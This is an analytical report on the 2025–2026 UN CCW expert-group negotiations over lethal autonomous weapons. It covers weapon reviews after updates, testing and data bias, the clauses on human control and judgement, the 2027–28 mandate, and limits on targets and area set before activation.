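Approval applies to the version of a weapon that the reviewers examined, but its software will usually change before long. Suppose engineers retrain the munition to recognise a new enemy missile launcher as well. A neural network, the kind of software commonly used to recognise images, stores what it has learned about all vehicles in one large set of numbers, and retraining may adjust many of them. The munition may get better at finding launchers but unintentionally get worse at telling buses from army trucks. The old test results therefore no longer establish how well it tells buses from trucks.

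A system that keeps learning in the field is even harder to review, because it may change between missions without any engineer modifying it. In 2018, delegations wondered whether such a system would need a new review every time it changed itself, which would be unworkable if it changed every few minutes. A state could instead freeze the software before the review, or allow learning only in functions that do not affect targeting, such as fuel use. Under a related safeguard in the December 2025 text, a system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

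Participants disagreed about which ordinary updates are big enough to need a review. The December text covered modifications with a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant", arguing that the word invited permissive interpretations. A later draft used "substantial", which Belgium and Mexico disliked. The United Kingdom proposed "material", which it said was more familiar to people who conduct reviews. The Chair adopted that word on 3 September, explaining that "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript.

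Whichever of these adjectives is used, engineers may not know whether a change matters until they have tested it. Small updates can also add up to a different weapon even if no single update is material. Reviewers could guard against this by comparing each new version with the last one that passed a full review, not just with the version before it.

Other delegations objected to the provision itself. On the afternoon of 3 September the United States said it could not accept the sub-paragraph on modifications. Russia wanted to delete a sub-paragraph, evidently the same one, as redundant. That claim has some force, since Article 36 already covers an update that effectively creates a new weapon. Ukraine had answered on 2 September that rules for new weapons and rules for changes to existing ones serve different purposes. The United Kingdom objected that the draft would have made states check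 whether the modification complied with IHL, when they should check whether they can still use the modified weapon lawfully. Brazil suggested returning to an earlier American proposal about substantial changes to the circumstances in which a state may lawfully use the weapon.

The resistance is surprising in light of the 2018 report. Russia and the United States both took part in that session, and neither blocked consensus on the report, which calls for a review, where applicable, of any modification that significantly changes how forces use an existing weapon. The 2026 sub-paragraph was more precise about which functions matter, but its basic idea was already in the 2018 report.

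### Testing and realistic simulation

A legal review of an autonomous weapon can be no more reliable than the tests it is based on. In 2018 the group called for certification procedures, where feasible and appropriate, that cover "all likely or intended use scenarios". Covering them all would take a very large number of trials.

Suppose testers show the munition 300 buses and it leaves every one alone. If its true error rate is *p* per bus, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the testers can therefore rule out only error rates above roughly 1 per cent. If the munitions then encountered 2,000 buses during a war, a 1 per cent error rate would mean about 20 attacks. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

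Most armies cannot afford thousands of live trials, so they use simulations, which can vary the weather, traffic and camouflage at low cost. The calculation holds only if the buses in the test resemble those in the war. If the simulated city has no buses with luggage on the roof, even a million runs without an error will not show how the munition responds to them. The people who build the simulation may also overlook the same things the designers did.

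The argument over adjectives in the testing paragraph was about this assumption. The December 2025 text called for "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments. The July 2026 draft referred to realistic and variable environments, a requirement the ICRC considered essential to meaningful human control. The wording that delegations discussed on 2 September dropped both adjectives. Australia and Mexico asked to restore "realistic". A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security warned that deleting "variable" would allow tests in a narrow range of conditions, and suggested "representative and anticipated" environments. The United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary", since a state might establish a weapon's performance in other ways. Russia, which often favours shorter and looser texts, proposed a version on 3 September that kept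 "realistic simulations".

"Representative" is probably the most useful of these words. A simulation can look realistic and still leave out the situations that matter. Testers can check whether it is representative by comparing its traffic, terrain and weather with those of the place where the army expects to fight. They would have to repeat the comparison if the army were sent somewhere else.

Tests also have to look for mistakes that a human would hardly ever make. Gautam Shroff, then chief scientist at Tata Consultancy Services, told the group in 2018 that otherwise highly accurate deep-learning systems make glaring errors, sometimes with high confidence. A designer might program a munition to attack only when its software reports at least 99 per cent confidence, but this does little good if the software reports the same confidence when it is wrong.

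Some errors come from the data. In 2018, the group heard about an underwater vessel, still under development, that would compare sonar signals with an onboard ship registry and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian ship. Its developers expected this to improve compliance with IHL. But if the registry covered large merchant ships well and small fishing boats badly, the people on the fishing boats would have less protection, even if the sonar worked perfectly.

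The 2019 report only listed bias in data sets as a matter for further consideration. By December 2025 the rolling text said states should prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible", along with automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should", arguing that reducing bias is part of taking precautions, which IHL already requires. Peru preferred "to the extent feasible" to "as much as possible", which is closer to how IHL describes precautions. Better training data may reduce data bias, but automation bias arises when people use the system's interface, so testers have to include real operators in their trials to find it.

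### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

Four technical terms caused more trouble than the rest of the testing provisions. On 3 September a speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions of them:

- **Predictability** means being able to anticipate reliably how a system will behave and perform under foreseeable conditions.
- **Reliability** is the probability that it will function correctly.
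- **Traceability** means recording and keeping its inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them.
- **Explainability** means that people can understand those inputs, outputs and behaviour.

An unreliable weapon can still be predictable. If a munition always mistakes one model of bus for an army truck, the error is quite predictable once testers have found it, and a commander can keep the munition away from bus routes. Another munition may make fewer mistakes overall but with no visible pattern, so the commander knows roughly how many errors to expect but not where. Since proportionality and precautions require an attacker to foresee the effects of a particular attack, the second munition could be harder to use lawfully despite its lower error rate.

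The terms went in and out of the text during 2026. The December 2025 version did not contain them, and some participants in informal consultations in January complained that earlier agreed language was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. All four were in the July draft. On 2 September, France, Australia and Singapore asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia argued that a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within IHL. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with IHL. The United Kingdom pointed out that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. It saw traceability as the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output, and suggested referring only to explainability. The next morning's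 draft instead kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", which Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted.

The Utrecht speaker had suggested putting the substance of the terms into other paragraphs in case delegations could not agree on the words. A ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already requires predictability. Provisions on testing and data bias deal with reliability, and a requirement that people understand a weapon's effects covers much of explainability. Only traceability was not adequately covered elsewhere, so the speaker proposed adding a sentence to have states keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a system had functioned.

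According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report has none of the four terms and no longer refers to design and development. The organization names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Russia had, however, tried to restore a passage from the 2019 report under which states must consider the risk of civilian casualties, and ways to reduce it, from design through to deployment. Under the same passage, they should also consider other risks where appropriate, such as unintended engagements and loss of control. Restoring the passage would have kept the early stages in the report, but it required states only to consider the risks, not to reduce them to a set level.

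If the Utrecht speaker was right, losing the word "traceable" does the most harm. Commanders don't need the word "predictable" if the law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can anticipate. But without logs, investigators cannot reconstruct a strike, and engineers may never learn of a fault in how their munition responds to buses.

The report kept the life-cycle approach. Presenting it to the preparatory meeting the following week, the Chair described a range of measures for reducing risk at various stages. According to the United Nations transcript, these rest on a requirement that the use of LAWS and their expected effects "can be understood". Under the December text, states were to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood". The Chair had explained the change on 3 September by saying that an understanding is difficult to ensure. This was a reasonable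 concern, since no ministry can guarantee what an officer understands. But the older wording applied to the people who use the weapon, while a state might satisfy the newer wording with a thorough test report that the officer launching the munition has never read.

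## What the expert reports say about control and judgement, and with what legal force

A test report limits a weapon only if somebody acts on it. The GGE's texts address this in a separate clause on human judgement and control over a LAWS, which lists measures for exercising them. Canada called this part of the draft the heart of the final session's discussions. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the clause lost an adjective and several of its measures, and the words "judgement" and "control" swapped places. States still disagree about whether the clause describes a legal duty.

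### Where the terms came from

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An early law article, *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict*, called the directive the most extensive public statement by any state on how it meant to proceed. The directive sets no minimum level, and American officials decide what is appropriate for each weapon and situation.

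The British campaign group Article 36 proposed the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control that exists only on paper, such as when an operator approves every target within a second because the screen recommends it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) described the aim as ensuring that human perception and judgement inform the decision to use lethal force "in a specific instance". This is a demanding test for weapons such as the Harpy, whose crew decides to attack any radar of a stored type that turns up in the search area. It is debatable whether that counts as a decision about the particular radar the munition hits.

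On this view judgement is part of control, but the United States treats them as different things. Its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction pointed out that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement, by pressing a button reflexively whenever the machine recommends a strike. That is a fair criticism of the word "control" alone, though campaigners added "meaningful" to address it. A commander can also exercise judgement without control, by thinking hard about an attack and then launching a munition that nobody can stop from entering the next town.

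Other bodies have blurred the distinction between control and judgement. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) lists "significant control, effective control or appropriate levels of human judgement" as possible levels of human control, which treats the American phrase about judgement as another level of control.

As a compromise, the Chair used both "control" and "judgement" and qualified them with "context-appropriate". According to Digital Watch, the rolling text of November 2024 prohibited states from employing LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. In 2025 the Chair asked delegations what the adjective implied. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces the questions, which asked whether IHL always required direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether the term acknowledged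 that people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance beforehand. The adjective was useful because it let governments leave these questions unanswered and read it as requiring supervision in most contexts or in only a few.

In March 2026, at a session covered by Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This would have removed the word "control", which describes what a person can do about the weapon. Good faith and care describe how the person behaves. The mood among campaigners by the final session showed in the title of a side event on UNODA's programme, which included the phrase "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

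### How judgement differs from control

Pakistan offered the clearest definitions at the GGE's September 2025 session. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), summarises them. Human judgement means deciding the legal questions of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Human control means the ability to carry out those decisions, including the authority to start an attack and the practical power to suspend or redirect it. Control also includes setting a weapon's area, duration and target profile.

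In the example of the munition that searches for a radar on the edge of a town, the commander exercises judgement by deciding that the radar is worth the danger to the people nearby for the next hour. The commander exercises control by keeping the search area off the town centre and setting a one-hour limit. If the commander learns that the air raid has been cancelled, deciding that the radar no longer justifies the risk is also judgement, but the decision has no effect unless the commander can stop the munition.

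South Africa, Australia, Mexico and the United Kingdom also separate judgement and control. The African Group, to which South Africa belongs, told the GGE on 31 August 2026 that judgement precedes and informs control. In the debate on testing, Australia similarly treated informing human judgement and limiting a weapon's effects as separate purposes. The United Kingdom, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, started from the judgements that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which covers precautions, requires of attackers. It said armed forces then put those judgements into effect through "measures of control", some governing people and others equipment. Canada added that human judgement determines how much control a situation requires and whether that control should be direct or indirect.

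Separating control from judgement helps locate a failure. If an officer approves a bad target because of poor intelligence, the remedy is better information and training. If the officer's decision was sound but the munition strayed, an engineer has to fix the weapon or the commander has to set tighter limits. Separating the two also makes it possible to accept one and resist the other, and much of the bargaining in 2026 was about that.

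### The clause from December 2025 to September 2026

The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS dealt with control in two paragraphs. Paragraph 6 of its third part described context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed" to keep the use and effects of LAWS within international law, in particular IHL. Under paragraph 7, states "should ensure" such judgement and control through measures that included:

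- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations;
- effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on the system changing its mission parameters significantly without human intervention;
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself;
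- a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects.

The text was already weaker than the November 2024 version because it no longer prohibited weapons without such control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that paragraphs 6 and 7 did not make clear that a lack of control warrants a ban. The 2024 wording would have required an army to stop using a weapon it could not control. Because the 2025 wording uses "should", an army that keeps using such a weapon goes against only a recommendation. It may also be breaking IHL, but someone would have to show that separately.

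The July 2026 draft moved the subject to paragraph 36 and referred to "human judgement and control", apparently without the adjective. Norway valued this version because it made clear that such control need not be constant and direct. The draft kept four measures, (a) to (d), which the ICRC praised as practical operational guidance. As the final session opened, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed the paragraph among the key elements to keep.

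On 1 September delegations debated a new version from the Chair, spread over four paragraphs. One set out the law that users must respect, another introduced "control and human judgement", a third dealt with context and the last with measures. Two days later the Chair took the whole text to an informal evening meeting, outside the recorded sessions. For the adopted version, the comparison below relies on the Chair's later presentation, delegations' recorded statements and published accounts of the report, not on the wording of the paragraph itself.

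| Element | December 2025 | June and July 2026 drafts | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Body of law | International law, in particular IHL | International law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Responsible chain of command | Included | Included | Apparently kept |
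| Regard for ethical considerations | Included | Included | Gone |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Included | Included | Apparently kept |
| Limit on number of engagements | Included | Included | Gone |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Gone | No sign of a return |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Included | Included | Accounts conflict |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Included | Included | Apparently kept |
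| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Included | Gone, according to 한겨레21 |
| Application to design and development | Included | Included | Gone |

"Apparently kept" means that the measure was in the drafts and that neither Human Rights Watch nor 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions.

Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. But the Chair's own description, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, uses a slightly wider phrase proposed by the United States, "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway, which preferred the older wording, read this phrase as covering human rights law to the extent that it applies during a war. The difference may be small for a weapon used in battle, but the phrase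 gives no guidance on police use.

The Korean magazine reports that the clause on mission parameters was dropped. Yet on the afternoon of 4 September Türkiye stated its understanding of a paragraph 36(d), which evidently concerned mission parameters. The clause may have been dropped in the last few hours, or it may have survived in different words, since Israel had asked to replace the reference to human authorisation with a ban on changes that would violate IHL. That would alter the clause substantially, because the older wording requires a person to approve a significant change, whereas Israel's would let the system make the change itself as long as the result was lawful, possibly without anyone knowing.

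If 한겨레21 is right, the most serious loss is the ban on using a LAWS whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC regarded the ban as an application of the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks. According to 한겨레21, Israel argued on 2 September that IHL requires only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, and that surprises are common on the battlefield. The United States considered the paragraph redundant because another one already confined LAWS to lawful uses. Austria replied that the provision had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing obligations.

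Indiscriminate attacks remain illegal, because deleting a restatement of the law doesn't change the law. But the deletion removes an agreed statement of what the ban on them means for weapons that choose their own targets. It also leaves less reason to hope that other provisions in the report will make up for the missing word "predictable".

Dropping the limit on the number of engagements was a smaller loss. Norway accepted that the phrase "scale of operation" already covered it, but wanted the words restored because requiring a new authorisation after a set number of strikes is a practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions. The ICRC, Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also wanted them restored.

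### What "control and human judgement" changes

The word "human" applies to both nouns in "human judgement and control", but only to judgement in the new order, "control and human judgement". Pakistan warned on 1 September that the new order could be read to mean that "a machine could control itself". It saw no actor other than people who could exercise control, since people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon.

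The United Kingdom supported the change but did not entirely share that premise. When Portugal said that control must be inherently human, the British delegate answered that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls that compliance may require. Another might be software that turns a munition back at the edge of an area set by a person. Both delegations could probably accept that software, but they would disagree about a system that worked out its own boundary from general instructions to avoid civilians. The new phrase accommodates such a system more easily than the old one.

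Israel argued instead that presenting human judgement and control as a single concept strongly suggests that humans continue to control the weapon while it operates. It wanted a phrase without that suggestion because it counts design and planning as ways to exercise judgement. Reversing the order of the words does loosen the link, although neither order specifies a time.

The version under debate on 1 September partly addressed Pakistan's point, because its next sentence began by stating that human beings exercise such control "directly or indirectly". Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because of this clarification, and Canada made its support conditional on keeping the role of human beings in the text. The provisions on accountability also referred to a responsible human chain of command and control, which Armenia welcomed two days later. That phrase, however, concerns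 how armies are organised more than what a munition does. The change of order has little immediate effect if the sentence about human beings survived the informal talks. According to the Chair, the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and human judgement, which suggests that similar wording survived.

States criticised the rest of that sentence for different reasons. It allowed indirect control "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use will comply with the law. Israel objected that this might require a human determination for each use, which it said IHL does not demand. Pakistan feared that the determination would replace control, because a state could satisfy the paragraph by making it in good faith, "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to constrain the weapon afterwards. New Zealand similarly worried that the compliance requirement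 might apply only to the determination and not to the weapon itself.

Ireland proposed that people must make the necessary judgements and retain the capacity to give effect to them throughout the operation of the system. Singapore thought this implied constant control and contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway, which supported a version of the Irish text, disagreed. It said that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. This reading is narrower than the one Singapore feared, but "throughout the operation" is an odd way to express it, and Norway's own amendment used "through" instead.

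Japan agreed with the African Group that judgement comes before control and informs it, but supported the final phrase, which puts control first. The 2024 text also mentioned control before judgement, if Digital Watch paraphrased it closely. The 2026 change was to the position of the word "human".

### Whether existing law requires human control

The United States and Russia hold that IHL contains no separate requirement of human control and that the term is too open to interpretation to serve as one. Russia does not deny that control is useful but objects only to an international standard for it. The American delegate said that the text should accurately state any legal principle it reflects and make clear where it deals with something else.

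Israel made the argument most fully on 1 September. It said that judgement and control are "not themselves a standalone rule of IHL" but possible means of supporting compliance, and that the clause should therefore focus on the legal outcome and let states choose the decision-making process. The objection that "control" is vague also has some force, because the word might mean anything from drawing a boundary on a map before launch to steering the munition all the way to its target. A defence ministry that accepted a duty of control would not know whether its existing weapons met it.

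One reply is that much of IHL is equally open to interpretation. No treaty fixes how many deaths are "excessive" or what counts as "feasible", yet armies apply both words. Panama added that, after more than ten years of discussion, human control is neither new nor vague. The first claim is persuasive, but the second is less so, because delegates were still arguing about the meaning that afternoon. A better reply is that IHL regulates conduct as well as outcomes. An attacker who skips the required check of the target breaks the rule on precautions even if the target turns out to be lawful.

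The United Kingdom and Australia treat control as a means of complying with IHL. The United Kingdom says the duty is to make the judgements that Article 57 requires, and that armed forces use control to put those judgements into practice. The ICRC starts from a similar position. It told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC considers this requirement part of existing law because users must already be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

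States and the ICRC disagree about whether the listed measures are required. The ICRC considered every measure necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details vary. It argued that the measures were already a minimum, that they set no thresholds for area or duration, and that they reflect what armies do with existing weapons. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel described them as tools for particular circumstances and said that South Korea and the United States shared this understanding. It wanted the introduction to read "can include, where appropriate". Bangladesh feared that such permissive wording would make the safeguards optional. The Chair's version of 1 September presented the measures as neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called "quite clever".

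If control is treated purely as a means, a state may claim to have found another means. Pakistan came close to this objection when it distinguished care from capacity. It welcomed an American suggestion that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control. But if giving effect meant only that personnel act with care and diligence, a diligent commander would have met the obligation whatever the weapon could do. For example, an officer might study the intelligence for days and then launch a munition with no limit on where it can fly. That officer has been careful but cannot confine the attack. This would seem to satisfy the American phrase of March 2026, which refers to good faith and care, but not the ICRC's standard.

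Austria and Mexico argue that the technology calls for a new rule. According to JURIST, they led the campaign for a binding protocol at the November conference, along with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama. Supporters of a treaty argued there that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. In September, Austria had asked for legal clarity to prevent "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" from undermining the law. Norway made a similar argument for keeping the phrase "human control". It reasoned that as machines take over more tasks that people once had to perform, the human part in the use of force shrinks unless states decide to protect it.

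Russia objects to a new rule on the grounds that existing law is sufficient. Arguing for one also carries a tactical risk. If a government argues that only a new treaty can require human control, it implies that present law does not, and its opponents can quote it if the negotiations fail. The ICRC avoids this by presenting a treaty as a way to make existing duties specific and add some prohibitions, as states did with land mines.

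These positions can lead to different legal conclusions even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a munition searches a wide area for six hours, destroys two military radars and harms no civilians. If only the outcome matters legally, there is no objection to the attack. If the law requires judgement, with control as the means of applying it, a lawyer would still ask whether the commander could, at launch, reasonably foresee and limit the effects, and might conclude that the commander could not. A new treaty could set fixed limits on time or area and make the operation unlawful for exceeding them. Such limits would be easier to apply but would sometimes forbid attacks that endangered nobody.

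### Türkiye's statement and the standing of the report

The adopted report is not a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, France reminded the group on 3 September that it had no mandate to negotiate one. Portugal said that delegates were neither codifying nor developing international law. But lawyers may cite a text that 128 states did not block as evidence of how governments understand their existing obligations. A delegation worried about this can record its own interpretation before the report is adopted.

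On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control over a weapon "at every phase of its use". It added that the clause on mission parameters does not preclude autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person has already authorised. It maintained that the elements create no new obligations and should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. It also rejected any duty to share source code or training data.

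The statement expresses Türkiye's understanding and does not bind other states. No delegation contested it in the recorded meeting, but this is weak evidence of agreement given the hour and the unfinished report.

The two main points of Türkiye's formula are also less divisive than they sound. Few states in the debate were asking for constant direct control, and the Norwegian proposal, which Pakistan was happy to consider, expressly ruled it out. Both the ICRC and the United Kingdom could accept that the text goes no further than existing IHL, because they think existing IHL already requires a good deal. The formula does not settle the real disagreement, which is how much existing law requires. It does prevent the report from being used as a source of anything beyond that law, so a government that wants a stricter standard would have to negotiate it later.

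### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria had already warned that another deliberative mandate would resolve none of the outstanding issues. It wanted the elements to serve as the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions".

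On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. According to JURIST, the group is to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States will decide on the form only when the drafting is complete. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia had raised procedural objections. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that had never appeared in that form in the GGE's text.

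During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This count shows how far the mandate falls short of what most participants would have accepted. It covers a broader category than the 76 states that supported a move to negotiations in September, so the difference is not evidence that 22 governments changed their positions in two months.

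Leaving open whether the text becomes a treaty or a voluntary document will probably make the clause on control harder to write. Governments can accept firm language more easily in a document they know is voluntary. If the same words might end up in a treaty, a cautious delegation has to treat every "must" as a future obligation. The argument over whether the measures are requirements or examples is therefore likely to return in 2027.

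### Human control outside the Geneva talks

A related dispute broke out in early 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that operate without human involvement. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Like American officials in Geneva, the department held that the law sets the limits and resisted additional ones. A supplier's refusal can affect what an army buys, but it does not bind armies that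 use other suppliers.

The other development came from the meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". "Involved" is weaker than "control", since a person who only approves the mission plan is still involved. Without an agreed text, neither government has committed to a particular kind of involvement, or to having a person approve each attack.

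## Limits set before the weapon is activated

A commander who does not approve individual strikes can still decide what kinds of object a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These four limits recur in the GGE's drafts, but JURIST reported that the November conference did not order negotiations on a treaty that could make them binding. Even governments that resist a common standard treat such limits as a form of control. According to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025), Russia, at an online meeting in May 2025, named limits on target types, duration, area and scale as ways to exercise control without directing the weapon.

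The limits matter legally because the commander does not know which object the weapon will strike. On the ICRC's reading of IHL, the commander must therefore be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops. Each limit reduces the number of situations the commander must consider. A careful officer can go through most of the possibilities for a munition that can attack only one type of radar in one valley for ten minutes, but nobody could do so for one that attacks any army vehicle in a province for a week.

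### The SIPRI-ICRC scheme

Most of the limits in the GGE's drafts appear in a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorted the possible controls into three types:

- controls on the weapon's parameters of use, such as its target types, area, duration and destructive effects, along with fail-safe mechanisms;
- controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out of the area;
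- controls through human-machine interaction, such as supervising the weapon and stopping it.

The study drew on a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts applied these controls to fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination of controls suited every case. The experts disagreed about why the controls were needed. Some thought better technology might eventually make them unnecessary, while others thought IHL would require human judgement however good the technology became. But both groups accepted all three types of control as a practical minimum, which may help explain why the limits have been easier to agree on than the phrase "human control".

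Controls can partly make up for each other. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile, a smaller area and better fail-safes. If the enemy might jam the radio link, the commander cannot count on stopping the weapon later, so the limits set beforehand matter more. Boulanin and colleagues still doubt that limits on the weapon alone would be enough in most modern combat, because the surroundings change too quickly.

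### Target types and target profiles

To limit the types of target, the commander or the designers choose a category, such as tanks, and give the weapon a profile of it. The profile may include heat, weight, speed, radio emissions or the object's appearance on camera. The weapon attacks any object whose sensor readings are close enough to the profile.

A match with the target profile is evidence about an object's physical properties. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A camera cannot measure either condition, so before activation somebody has to have good reason to believe that whatever matches the profile in that area will also meet the legal test.

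This belief is more reasonable for some targets than for others. The ICRC gives the example of a profile of an enemy submarine, based on its sonar signature, shape and direction of travel, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. It contrasts this with a profile of the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which may also match trucks in which civilians are fleeing. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* likewise argues for limiting target types, because fewer types can mean fewer civilian vehicles that happen to fit a profile.

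Designers can make a profile stricter by requiring more features to match, but the weapon will then miss more real targets. A truck under a camouflage net may no longer have the right outline, and its crew can change its heat signature by turning off the engine. If munitions keep returning without finding a target, the commander has a reason to loosen the profile. The enemy can also exploit a strict profile by building decoys that match it.

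The commander needs to know what else might match the target profile. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the user did not know whether anything besides military vehicles could. Yet the campaign group Article 36 found no clear requirement in the rolling text for users to understand a system and its potential effects in the context of use. Its paper *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* lists this as one of two major omissions, which later drafts partly repaired. Without such an understanding, the other limits are hard to set sensibly, because an officer who does not know that the profile also fits ambulances cannot judge whether a search area is small enough.

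### Military objectives by nature and by use

An object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars qualify by nature. The ICRC gives the examples of a hill that qualifies by location, a bridge that qualifies by purpose because enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel that qualifies by use because it temporarily houses troops.

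The borrowed bus in the ICRC's August 2026 paper is a military objective because of its use, and only while it carries troops. Suppose the army uses the bus to carry troops from eight to ten in the morning, and at nine the enemy launches a munition whose target profile matches that model of bus. A strike at half past nine would hit a military objective, but a strike at half past ten would hit a civilian object with the same shape and engine heat. A tank would still be a military objective at half past ten.

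Objects that qualify as military objectives by purpose are even harder to identify, because their status depends on how the enemy intends to use them. For example, a bridge's appearance doesn't show whether an enemy column is on its way to cross it.

The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. It claims only that this lowers the risk. Even a strike on a tank must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A strike on a tank that its crew abandoned months ago may not, though that tank would probably match the weapon's target profile better than a camouflaged one in working order.

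According to Article 36, the November 2024 draft restricted use to objects that are military objectives by nature. The December 2025 GGE on LAWS text used only the words "military objects". The ICRC cites this as the same restriction, but a government could read it as covering the bus while soldiers are on board. The Chair dropped the restriction from the July 2026 draft, and in August 2026 the ICRC proposed a new sub-paragraph that restored the words "by nature".

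The restriction would put an army at a disadvantage against an opponent that moves its men and rockets in ordinary pickup trucks. The army could not send autonomous munitions after the trucks, and the opponent would have one more reason to use such trucks. But a target profile is also least reliable for separating fighters from everyone else on the road in this situation. The army could still attack a particular truck with a weapon that a person aims.

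### Area

A commander can limit the area in which the weapon operates by programming a boundary, fixing the weapon in place or steering it remotely. A smaller area usually contains fewer civilians and fewer objects that resemble the target, and it is easier to check. A reconnaissance drone might inspect two square kilometres shortly before the launch, but by the time it had covered two hundred, its first pictures would be out of date. Planners can also exclude places inside the boundary, such as schools and hospitals, but the list of exclusions will be out of date if their map is.

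Boundaries can fail in several ways. If the enemy sends false satellite signals, the munition may search the wrong valley while its software places it in the permitted one. A large warhead can kill people outside the boundary. A software boundary also cannot stop civilians from walking or driving into the area.

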